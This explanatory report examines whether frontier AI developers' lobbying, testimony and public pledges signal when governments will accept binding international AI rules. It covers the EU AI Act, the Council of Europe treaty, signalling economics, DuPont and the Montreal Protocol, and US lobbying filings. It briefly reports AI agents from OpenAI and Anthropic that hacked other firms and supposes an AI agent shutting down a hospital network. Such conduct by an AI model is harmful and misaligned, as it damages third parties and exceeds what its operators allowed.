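# AI companies' lobbying and public positions as signals for international AI rules

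## The companies, the governments and what counts as a binding international rule

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 the largest of them have asked governments to regulate AI, and some have asked for rules that would apply across borders. They have also lobbied against particular bills, and several have changed position more than once. Over the same period governments have signed declarations, negotiated a treaty and, in Europe, passed a law that carries fines. A company's position is whatever it asks governments to do or not to do, whether in a blog post, in testimony or in a lobbying meeting. These positions might give an early indication of when governments will accept binding limits on AI, meaning legal restrictions on developing or releasing it that a public authority can enforce. But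 because companies also watch governments, their positions may only follow what officials have already decided.

### The companies

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, earns most of its money from subscriptions and from charging other businesses to use models that run on servers it controls. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells access to its Claude models in the same way but depends more on business customers. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so advertising pays for much of its research. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also relies on advertising, and it became known in AI for releasing the weights of its Llama models for free. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. The main Chinese developers, including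 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, have also published the weights of many of their models, and the Chinese government requires companies to register public chatbots before launch.

Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, come into the story at points.

A company's business model affects which rules would hurt it most. A company that sells access to its models can screen users and switch off a dangerous model, but one that has published a model's weights can do neither. A law that made developers responsible for later misuse would therefore threaten the second company's whole method of distribution. An enforced pause would probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Alphabet or Meta, because OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell except their models.

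### From declarations to inspection

International arrangements on AI range from statements that impose no duties to, at least in theory, treaties with inspectors. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is at the weak end. In it, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm, but the declaration placed no obligation on anyone. Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies went a little further by promising to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they would set themselves. This is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it.

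A shared technical standard works differently, because outsiders can check a company against it. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and accredited auditors certify companies that meet them. No government enforces it, though a legislature could write such a standard into law.

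The EU's AI Act is a regional law, but it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. The duties on such models began in August 2025, and the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these dangers.

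A provider in breach faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, and refusing an information request is itself a punishable breach, as a lawyer explained in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and ranks its powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI.

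The Commission has been slower to use those powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further detail on safety incidents involving their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter from civil society groups urging the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Lawyers also dispute how far the Act reaches. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported their objections in the case of OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents, which had hacked other firms.

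The treaty on the list is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 outside countries, including the US, Canada, Israel and Japan, and adopted it in May 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and counts 21 signatories. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. China has not signed.

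The treaty is binding in form but not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so all three of those are still missing. The treaty enters into force after a three-month waiting period following the fifth ratification, so even if the remaining ratifications all came in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027. The delay alone is weak evidence of reluctance, since the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime opened for signature in November 2001, entered into force in July 2004 and now has 84 parties.

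The convention's content matters more for frontier developers than its timing, because a government could ratify it and change little for its largest AI company. A state that joins must apply the convention to its public authorities, but for private companies it may either apply the same obligations or take what the text calls "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will cover companies through the AI Act. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The convention does not cap what a developer may train, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

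A treaty with inspections would be among the strongest forms of binding rule, and AI has none. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit declared chemical plants, and a member state can demand a short-notice inspection on another's territory. The nearest equivalents for AI are only proposals. Canada has suggested an international Technology Stability Board. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares five companies' policy statements, reports that Anthropic has raised the idea of a treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The model would be SALT, the US-Soviet arms limitation talks of the 1970s. SALT's signatories relied on satellites to count missile silos, but satellites cannot see what runs inside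 a data centre.

### How to tell whether a government is willing

Ministers endorse international rules easily and often. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact built on the principle that humans must always control AI, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). But Britain has not ratified the Council of Europe convention, which it signed in September 2024. A forecaster would draw different conclusions from the speech and the ratification record. The record is the better guide because it has dates and because making it takes time and political capital.

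Forecasters can therefore judge a government's willingness to accept binding limits by its observable acts. One early act is giving negotiators a mandate. In November 2022 the EU's member governments authorised the Commission to negotiate the convention on the Union's behalf, well before there was a text to sign. Signing comes later and is a bigger commitment, but a later government can leave the treaty unratified. The US signed on 5 September 2024, under President Biden, and has not ratified. Votes in a legislature are harder to back out of, and they also show the size of the opposition. The European Parliament consented to the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

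Domestic laws belong on the list when governments could later link them. In its declaration on companies, for example, the EU used an existing law to carry out a treaty. Two countries with similar duties on testing and incident reporting could recognise each other's audits without starting from scratch.

A government's discretionary control over model releases is probably not evidence that it would accept a binding international rule. In June 2026 the US government issued a directive to halt foreign use of Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the episode as further proof that the country needs a more stable regulatory system. By October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing a "de facto" licensing system for models, under a framework that the administration had not published. Both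 cases show that Washington can control a release when it wants to. But a government that accepts a binding limit gives up some freedom to waive the rule for its own companies, while discretionary control requires no such concession. Such control may even work against international rules, and Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

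### Why the United States and China matter most

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are all American, and most of the other developers near the frontier are Chinese. An agreement that left out both countries would leave nearly all the most capable models uncovered. The EU can set conditions on what companies sell to Europeans, but it cannot stop a training run in Texas or Hangzhou. Enforcing its rules also risks US retaliation. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law.

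An agreement that included only the US or only China would be hard to keep, because each country's progress gives the other an argument against restraint. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the US lose its lead. Anthropic considers the same rivalry a reason for talks with Beijing.

In the US, a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and only the president can ratify it. A Congress that favours limits can pass a domestic statute long before a treaty, if the president signs the statute or both chambers override a veto. Domestic law is therefore likely to be the earlier thing to watch.

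### Leading and lagging

Take some change in government conduct that has a date, such as a vote or a ratification. A company's position leads that change if it comes before it and makes it more probable. Written out, the position must be earlier, and

P(change | the company takes the position) > P(change | it does not).

A position lags if it follows the change. For example, the EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which guides compliance with the Act, so their signatures could not have helped anyone predict the law.

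A company's position is a leading signal of a law only if learning of it would have justified raising the estimated chance that the law would pass. Taking the position before the law passes is not enough. A company that asks for regulation every autumn will have asked before any law that passes in winter, but its request doesn't help predict whether one will pass that winter.

A company's public position can also come before a government's without causing it. An incident may prompt both to change their positions, with the company publishing first. Or officials may tell a company that a rule is coming, and the company may announce its support before the rule is public. For a forecaster who sees only public statements, the company's announcement is still an early signal, even though the company was following the government.

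Whether a company's position came before or after government action can also depend on which government act one dates. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that in early September 2026 OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluation before release. Days later, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as still the most supportive company in bipartisan Senate Commerce Committee talks that might advance that week. If those talks had produced a law, OpenAI's request would have come before the statute but after the committee began its work.

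### December 2026

On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leaders of three frontier developers made public statements on AI rules within hours of one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training or release. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with laboratories proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, endorsed Burnham's pact. American companies agree only in part, since Google's written proposal would have developers certify their own models before release, and Zuckerberg rejects the idea of pre-release review.

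The US government prefers voluntary commitments to regulation. In July it was negotiating voluntary standards for the release of new models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*), and in September it reached a voluntary accord with six companies. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that come to serve the firms they regulate. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits but the makers of small custom models cannot.

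VandeHei and Allen found no new laws in the eleven weeks between Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, and the November appeals. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and the new members take their seats in January 2027. According to the voter surveys that Uuk cites, worries about AI and data centres were part of the reason Democrats won.

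## Why a company's position might say something about what governments will do

Suppose a frontier developer asks for mandatory audits of AI models, and a legislature requires them a year later. The company may have persuaded the legislators. It may have learned that the bill was likely to pass and supported it to get a say in the details. An accident may have alarmed both the company and the legislators. Or the company may have asked for audits under a world treaty, hoping to hold off a national law, and got one anyway. The request came first in every case, but its value as evidence of what governments will do depends on which of these happened.

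### Companies that inform or persuade governments

Companies know things that officials don't, such as what an unreleased model can do or how much a safety test costs. In *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000), the economists Grossman and Helpman describe interest groups as useful advisers whom policymakers must treat warily because the groups have a stake in the outcome.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a policymaker can learn from such an adviser. In their model, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender faces no penalty for being insincere. The sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and under certain assumptions the message becomes more informative as the two sides' interests converge. For example,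 an official who asks how dangerous a model is on a scale of 0 to 100 might learn only that the answer is above 40.

Grossman and Helpman's *Special Interest Politics* (2001) has a version with two possible states of the world. Adapted to AI, it runs as follows. The right strictness for a rule is 2 out of 10 if models pose little danger and 8 if they pose a lot. The official wants the rule to fit the danger. The company knows the danger and always wants a rule that is looser by *b* points. If the danger is high and the company admits it, the rule will be 8, which is *b* points stricter than the company would like. If it gives a false reassurance, the rule will be 2, which is 6 − *b* points looser than it would like. Honesty therefore pays only if

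*b* ≤ 6 − *b*, or *b* ≤ 3.

A company strongly biased against strict rules would offer reassurance whatever the facts, so officials learn nothing from it. An admission of danger from the same company is believable, since it has no reason to invent one. The reverse holds for a company that wants strict rules because they would hurt its rivals more than itself, so its warnings are the ones to doubt. In the model, it is also always possible that officials ignore companies altogether, in which case companies have no reason to be truthful.

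If several companies have biases in the same direction and speak publicly in turn, officials learn no more than they would from the least biased company alone. They learn more, though not everything, from companies with opposite biases. By this logic, a joint letter from five developers with similar businesses deserves little more weight than a letter from the least biased signatory. Agreement between a company that sells access to its models and one that gives away its model weights would be more informative.

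If a company is persuading officials, their views should move towards its specific proposal after they meet with it, and the law should contain details that first appeared in its submissions. A match between what a company wanted and what a law requires is much weaker evidence of persuasion. In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), the political scientists Hacker and Pierson point out that such a match can be a coincidence, or can arise because businesses adapted to the law after it passed.

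Companies can influence governments without lobbying, because governments that fear firms will invest elsewhere hold back from costly rules. Before the Great Depression, American state officials worried that social programmes would drive employers to other states. By 1929 only six states had old-age pension laws, and about 1,000 people nationwide received these pensions. The Depression shifted these decisions to the federal government, where a threat to move to another state carried no weight. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a frontier developer has more influence over California than over the federal government, and least over an agreement covering every country where it could train a model.

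### What a pledge has to cost

Officials and forecasters can learn more from a costly signal, an act that an insincere speaker would not find worth imitating. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which studies how employers judge applicants whose ability they can't observe. In Spence's example, able workers produce 2 units and others produce 1, while a given amount of schooling costs able workers half as much. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with a certain amount of schooling, between 1 and 2 units, only able workers find it worthwhile. Employers can then identify able workers by their schooling, even if it teaches them nothing.

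Suppose two AI companies both say they want binding limits, but only one means it. A reputation for sincerity is worth $100 million to either company, through government contracts and lighter supervision. Each can pledge to delay every new model by some number of weeks for outside testing. The sincere company would have done much of this testing anyway, so each week of delay costs it $10 million. The insincere company wants to release at once, so each week costs it $25 million.

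| Length of pledged delay | Sincere company's net gain | Insincere company's net gain | Who makes the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $80 million | $50 million | Both |
| 6 weeks | $40 million | –$50 million | Only the sincere company |
| 12 weeks | –$20 million | –$200 million | Neither |

The insincere company won't match a pledge longer than four weeks, the point at which its costs reach $100 million, and the sincere company won't pledge more than ten. Only a pledge of between four and ten weeks therefore shows that a company is sincere.

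The example assumes that a company keeps its pledge. If nobody checks, an insincere company can promise six weeks, release after one and collect most of the benefit, so the pledge no longer distinguishes it from a sincere company. The pledge is also a useful signal only if its cost depends on sincerity, and in practice the cost may differ for other reasons. A company whose next model is months from completion loses little by promising a delay, whatever it believes. Spence made a similar point about jobs, where a characteristic may work as a signal for some kinds of work but not others.

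Reputation can partly replace these costs in making a signal credible. The job seekers in Spence's model enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but frontier developers deal with the same officials year after year, and a developer that lies in one session can lose its hearing in the next. Even their free statements may therefore carry some information.

When a company gives something up to make a pledge, the pledge is evidence about the company, but a forecaster wants to know what the government will do. A sincere company may have no influence on that, while an insincere one may endorse a bill because its lobbyists have counted the votes and expect it to pass. In that case, the endorsement is quite good evidence that the bill will pass.

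### Companies that see a rule coming

Endorsing a bill after counting the votes is an example of strategic accommodation, which means supporting a rule one dislikes because one expects some rule to pass and wants to shape it. Hacker and Pierson place the possible policies along a line, with one side's favourites at the left end and the other's at the right. If only two options near the right end are still under discussion, the left side will back the one closer to its own favourites. An observer can infer which of the two it prefers, but not whether it wanted either.

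Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, found this behaviour in the archives on Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people over 65. In 1960 the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, and business groups helped to promote a modest programme of medical aid for the elderly poor, hoping to reduce demand for something larger. In November 1964 a Democratic landslide gave Medicare enough votes in Congress to pass. The doctors' association drafted a limited alternative and spent nearly $1 million advertising it. John Byrnes, a Republican congressman, drafted another, and in February 1965 a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote to him that industry could strongly support it. Congress added both alternatives to the Medicare bill, which President Johnson signed on 30 July.

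The manufacturers' letter came three months after the election and five months before the law. The letter alone was a good reason to raise the odds of a law, but anyone who already knew the election result would have learned almost nothing more from it, since by December the White House had counted a comfortable majority in the Senate. Companies' positions on AI in early 2027 will also need to be checked against what the election result already suggests, because they will follow an election that changed control of Congress.

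The political scientist Peter Swenson disputes this reading of Medicare. In *Misrepresented Interests* (2018), he argues that scholars infer too much from the official stands of national business organisations and wrongly dismiss evidence that businesses supported moderate reform. The historian Chapin (2019) agrees that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members. The dispute is about whose view an association expresses and how to read private letters, in which businesses had less reason to misstate their views. Swenson has cited private statements of support for welfare programmes as proof of sincerity. Broockman responds by comparing what the same people told different audiences and how their statements changed as the odds of a law changed. This doesn't establish what the typical employer thought, but it helps date and explain a change of position.

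When and how an AI company supports a bill can help show whether it wants the rule or is accommodating one it expects to pass. An accommodating company starts to support a bill after a committee vote or an election has made it likely to pass, and it backs the weakest version on offer. If the bill stalls, the company's support should fade. A company that wants the rule for its own sake has reason to speak up even when the bill looks hopeless.

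Broockman notes that a group may also oppose a bill it would accept, in the hope of winning further concessions. A company's objections in the last weeks before a vote may be bargaining, so they are weak evidence that the bill will fail.

### A shock that moves both

An accident can push companies and governments in the same direction without either influencing the other. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital network. Within a week a developer calls for mandatory incident reporting, and four months later a legislature requires it. The legislators might have acted just the same if the company had stayed silent. For a forecaster who has read about the accident,

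P(law | accident and company's position) ≈ P(law | accident),

so the company's statement adds little.

A company's position is a more useful signal of what governments will do if the company knows something the public doesn't. Developers see their own models' failures first, and a sudden change of position may be the first public sign of an incident that officials have heard about in private.

When a common cause such as an accident moves both companies and governments, companies with conflicting interests usually change position within the same few weeks, and so do governments that have little contact with any of them. The timing of these changes also depends on the date of the accident, whatever stage the relevant bill has reached.

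### Asking for a global rule to hold off a national one

A company can support a global treaty while opposing a bill now before a legislature, and still appear to favour regulation. Treaties take years, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows, so a legislature that agrees to wait for one may delay its own law for a long time.

A more respectable reason to prefer global rules is that a national law binds a company but not its foreign competitors. In the 1970s American regulators restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol sprays because scientists suspected the gases of damaging the ozone layer, but European governments rejected that approach. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the aerosol ban.

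The two motives lead to different behaviour. A company that wants delay will call for global rules when a national bill is advancing, ask legislators to wait, and be vague about which body should enforce the global rules. A company worried about foreign competition should be willing to accept a national rule until global rules exist, perhaps with a clause that relaxes it if other countries don't follow.

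If a company calls for a treaty to delay a national bill, the call is mainly evidence that the company takes the bill seriously. It is therefore a stronger sign that a national law will pass than that a treaty will. The doctors' programme of 1960 fits this pattern. It was meant to delay a larger programme that its backers feared, and the larger one became law five years later.

### Why a self-interested request can still predict a rule

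A company can profit from asking for regulation that raises its rivals' costs, as *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed. Suppose a new standard raises small firms' costs by $3 per customer, so they cut back and the market price rises by $2. If the dominant firm's own cost rises by only 50 cents per customer, it earns $1.50 more on each one, even if it sells no more than before. Its rivals don't need to go bankrupt, and it doesn't have to lose money first, as it would if it cut prices to drive them out.

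Fixed compliance costs can create such a gap. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion, and 10% from a company with sales of $100 million. David Sacks's complaint about mandatory audits depends on this difference, though a law that exempts small developers would remove much of it. The strategy also requires that customers have no good alternative. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the dominant firm gains no extra demand if customers would leave at the slightest price increase. Freely downloadable models from countries outside the rule are one such alternative. A company with this motive would therefore have reason to want a rule that also covers foreign developers and published weights, much as a sincere supporter of international limits would.

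Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such requests often succeed. Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, was surprised to find that industries did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. His example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition. Politicians could vote for the laws on the Baptists' moral grounds and win support from both groups.

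A bootlegger's support for a ban on alcohol sales is evidence that the ban will pass, since it has gained a well-funded supporter, but it isn't evidence that alcohol is harmful. Similarly, an AI company's request for licensing may be fairly good evidence about the prospects of licensing but poor evidence about the danger of AI.

The Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience* summarises a stronger form of the theory, in which a regulation needs support from both moralists and profiteers to emerge and last. Medicare counts against this if Broockman is right that the main business groups did not want it, because it passed and lasted anyway. Yandle's examples are also mostly rules that exist, so they can't show how often both groups wanted the same rule and failed to get it, which a forecaster would need to know.

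### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Researchers have traced the CFC industry's change of position closely enough to compare it with governments' actions. CFCs, used in refrigerators and foams, became controversial in 1974, when two chemists proposed that they destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The American chemical company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. In 1975 it pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and it lobbied Congress and regulators to delay action for two or three years while scientists investigated. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against them. Estimates of the damage then fell, the Reagan administration showed little interest, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

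In spring 1985, British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A year later, environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts in CFCs, and EPA officials were arguing that only an 85% reduction would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont's scientists began a review in June 1986 and concluded that growing CFC production would deplete ozone under almost every scenario. One of those scientists and the director of the industry's alliance also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont announced its support for international limits in September 1986. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by 2000, in September 1987.

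DuPont also expected to make money. CFCs had become a low-margin product, and the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that while the cheaper gases remained available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont preferred a treaty, even one weakened by compromise, to stricter American rules with a faster deadline.

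People still dispute whether DuPont led or followed. The company has said that it voluntarily committed to a complete phase-out of CFCs in March 1988, more than two years before governments adopted one in London. It has defended its earlier resistance by saying that ozone loss would be gradual, which left time for research. The campaign paper *Du Pont* argues that the company always planned to control the market for replacements once regulation came. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) describes nearly two decades of evasion, although the chemists' paper had appeared only fourteen years before the 1988 announcement. A manager at ICI, a British competitor, did not see the announcement as a great change, since it was already clear that CFCs would disappear.

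Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of dates. DuPont's 1988 decision came six months after the Montreal Protocol, more than two years before the London agreement of June 1990, and within a week of a scientific panel's finding that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Maxwell and Briscoe put the turning point in 1986, a year before the Protocol. By that dating, DuPont changed its position before the treaty, but more than a year after the discovery of the ozone hole and several months after the EPA renewed its pressure.

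DuPont's change of position still gave outsiders new information. The ozone hole was public knowledge, but outsiders could not easily tell whether substitutes were feasible. Once the industry conceded that it could develop them within five years, the case for a phase-out became much stronger. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, adds that the announcement broke the industry's united front, and that producers such as France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations and accepted it only after governments had signed.

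Falkner also shows that companies' investments helped shape the later negotiations. DuPont and Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, substitutes that still do some damage to ozone, while ICI moved faster to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. European governments other than France then began pressing for tighter limits on HCFCs than the US wanted. Anyone who knew what each company was building could have guessed much of this split.

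The Montreal Protocol may make companies' positions look more predictive than they usually are, because researchers study it for its success. Its conditions were also unusual, since fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the business and had a more profitable product to sell once governments restricted the old one. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that the economics of climate change would be less favourable. Frontier developers have no obvious substitute for frontier models, so limiting those models would probably cost them more than the Protocol cost DuPont.

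### What to record about each position

For each position a company takes, a forecaster should record the day the company first took it, along with the nearest elections, accidents and government acts. The venue matters because companies may tell different audiences different things, and because knowingly false testimony to Congress is a crime while an insincere blog post is not. If a trade association spoke, the record should not attribute its view to every member.

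The request should be specific enough to compare with a bill, such as a call for a licence before training above a stated threshold, rather than a call for "sensible guardrails", which would fit almost any law. It also matters whether the company wants a binding rule or a voluntary commitment, and which body it wants to enforce the rule. The last fact is what the company stands to lose, both by making the statement and by getting what it asks for. DuPont's positions in 1975 and 1986 show how these facts can differ.

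| Fact | DuPont, 1975 | DuPont, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A year after the first scientific warning | Over a year after the ozone hole's discovery, a year before the treaty |
| Venue | Public pledge, alongside lobbying of Congress and regulators | Public announcement, after the industry alliance's own |
| What it asked for | Two to three years' delay for research | Limits on worldwide CFC production |
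| Binding or voluntary | Voluntary pledge to stop if research showed a threat | Binding |
| Who would enforce it | Nobody outside the company | Governments, under a treaty |
| Cost to DuPont | Little while the science remained unsettled | Growth in a low-margin product, with dearer substitutes to sell instead |

Cost is the hardest entry to fill in because companies rarely publish what a rule would cost them, but their spending can give some indication. According to Falkner, DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. It revived the programme in 1986, before governments signed the Protocol, and spent more than $45 million in 1989 alone. The research budget fell when regulation looked unlikely and recovered when it looked likely, while the 1975 pledge stayed the same.

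## What lobbying filings and campaign money show

Frontier developers' closest equivalent to DuPont's research budget is their political spending, much of which US law requires them to disclose. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to file a quarterly report, form LD-2. Election law requires campaign groups to name many of their donors. China has no comparable public record.

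### One quarterly report, line by line

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is a fairly detailed filing. One of the company's lobbyists signed it on 20 July, the filing deadline.

On the quarterly lobbying form, a lobbying firm enters its income from a client on line 12, and an organisation with its own lobbyists enters its expenses on line 13. Both round to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and that figure covers every issue the company lobbied on. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) described the money as focused on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, but the form doesn't divide the total by topic, so that description can only be based on the list of topics.

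The filer then completes a separate page for each general subject, which has a three-letter code. Anthropic completed seven, for computers, science, defence, health, consumer issues, energy and labour. On line 16 of each page, it listed the specific matters it raised. The computer page has 25 entries, 12 of them numbered bills. The science page repeats all 25, and the other five pages add nothing new. Counting every entry on all seven pages gives 76, about three times the number of distinct matters.

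Other companies' filings give much less detail. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists expenses of $890,000, and its page on computer issues mentions only AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright, naming no bill.

On line 17, which covers the institutions that lobbyists contacted, Anthropic listed both chambers of Congress, the White House Office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. In its report for January to March, Anthropic (2026) had listed only Congress and the White House Office. It had never listed the Treasury before, according to تافي (2026), in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تنفق ملايين الدولارات على «جماعات الضغط»*, a *Financial Times* article that the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was then threatening sanctions on Chinese laboratories that he accused of training their systems on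 the outputs of American models. This practice, which the industry calls distillation, appears on Anthropic's line 16. The form does not require lobbyists to name the officials or members of Congress they met.

Line 18 names the lobbyists and, for newly listed ones, their recent government jobs. Anthropic's first-quarter report added three people. One was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another was deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026. These entries help explain a company's access to officials but don't show what it asked for.

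### What the form leaves out

The LD-2 form has no space for the side a company took, so two companies can describe opposite campaigns in the same words. Anthropic's entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act, for instance, reads "matters related to export controls and distillation". Nvidia and its competitor AMD also lobbied on export controls in early 2026, as Drecksler (2026) noted in *Anthropic spent $1.6M on lobbying in Q1 2026, outpacing OpenAI’s $1M*. Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia has argued against them.

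Older filings also don't include whether a company supported or opposed a bill. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from one lobbying engagement. One would have funded a national computing resource for researchers, and another would have imposed reporting and certification duties on some AI systems. OpenAI may have wanted all four to pass, or only the one funding the computing resource. Requiring lobbyists to disclose their position on a bill is feasible, since Colorado and Iowa already require it.

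Knowing who the lobbyists are doesn't solve the problem either. Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026 (*Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026). Thirty of them worked at outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

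The Lobbying Disclosure Act also excludes several activities that best reveal a company's position. Testimony to a congressional committee, public speeches and written comments in an agency's public docket don't count as lobbying contacts. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying need not be listed as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can meet senators without the report naming the executive or the senators. Advertising aimed at voters doesn't count as lobbying under the Act, and contacts with state governments go into separate state registers. Trade associations file their own reports, which don't show what each member wanted.

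The reports also arrive late. If a lobbyist met a senator on 1 April, the public might not learn the subject until 20 July, 110 days later. Companies' requests to Congress after the November 2026 election will first appear in reports due on 20 January 2027.

### The EU's register

The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission share a Transparency Register, which companies update once a year. Each company reports its lobbying costs as a range, the number of staff involved, the EU laws and policies it follows, and the associations it belongs to. It doesn't report how much it spent on each law or which side it took. No law requires companies to register, but senior Commission officials must not meet lobbyists who haven't.

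Senior European Commission officials publish the date and subject of each meeting with lobbyists, and since 2025 they have also had to publish minutes. A forecaster can therefore tell whether a company met with officials before or after a particular vote, which is rarely possible with an LD-2. Detailed minutes may also show what the company wanted.

### What the companies spent

OpenAI registered as a federal lobbying organisation in October 2023, according to Ithildin, an unofficial compilation of public records. Anthropic began filing its own reports in 2024. Its quarterly lobbying expenses rose from $100,000 in early 2024 to $1.56 million in early 2026, according to filings collected by Legilist. The early 2026 figure matches the official record. The table gives expenses in millions of dollars.

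| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.26 | No report of its own | About 19 |
| 2024 | 1.76 | 0.72 | About 24 |
| 2025 | About 3.0 | 3.13 | About 26 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 7.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 | 5.99 |

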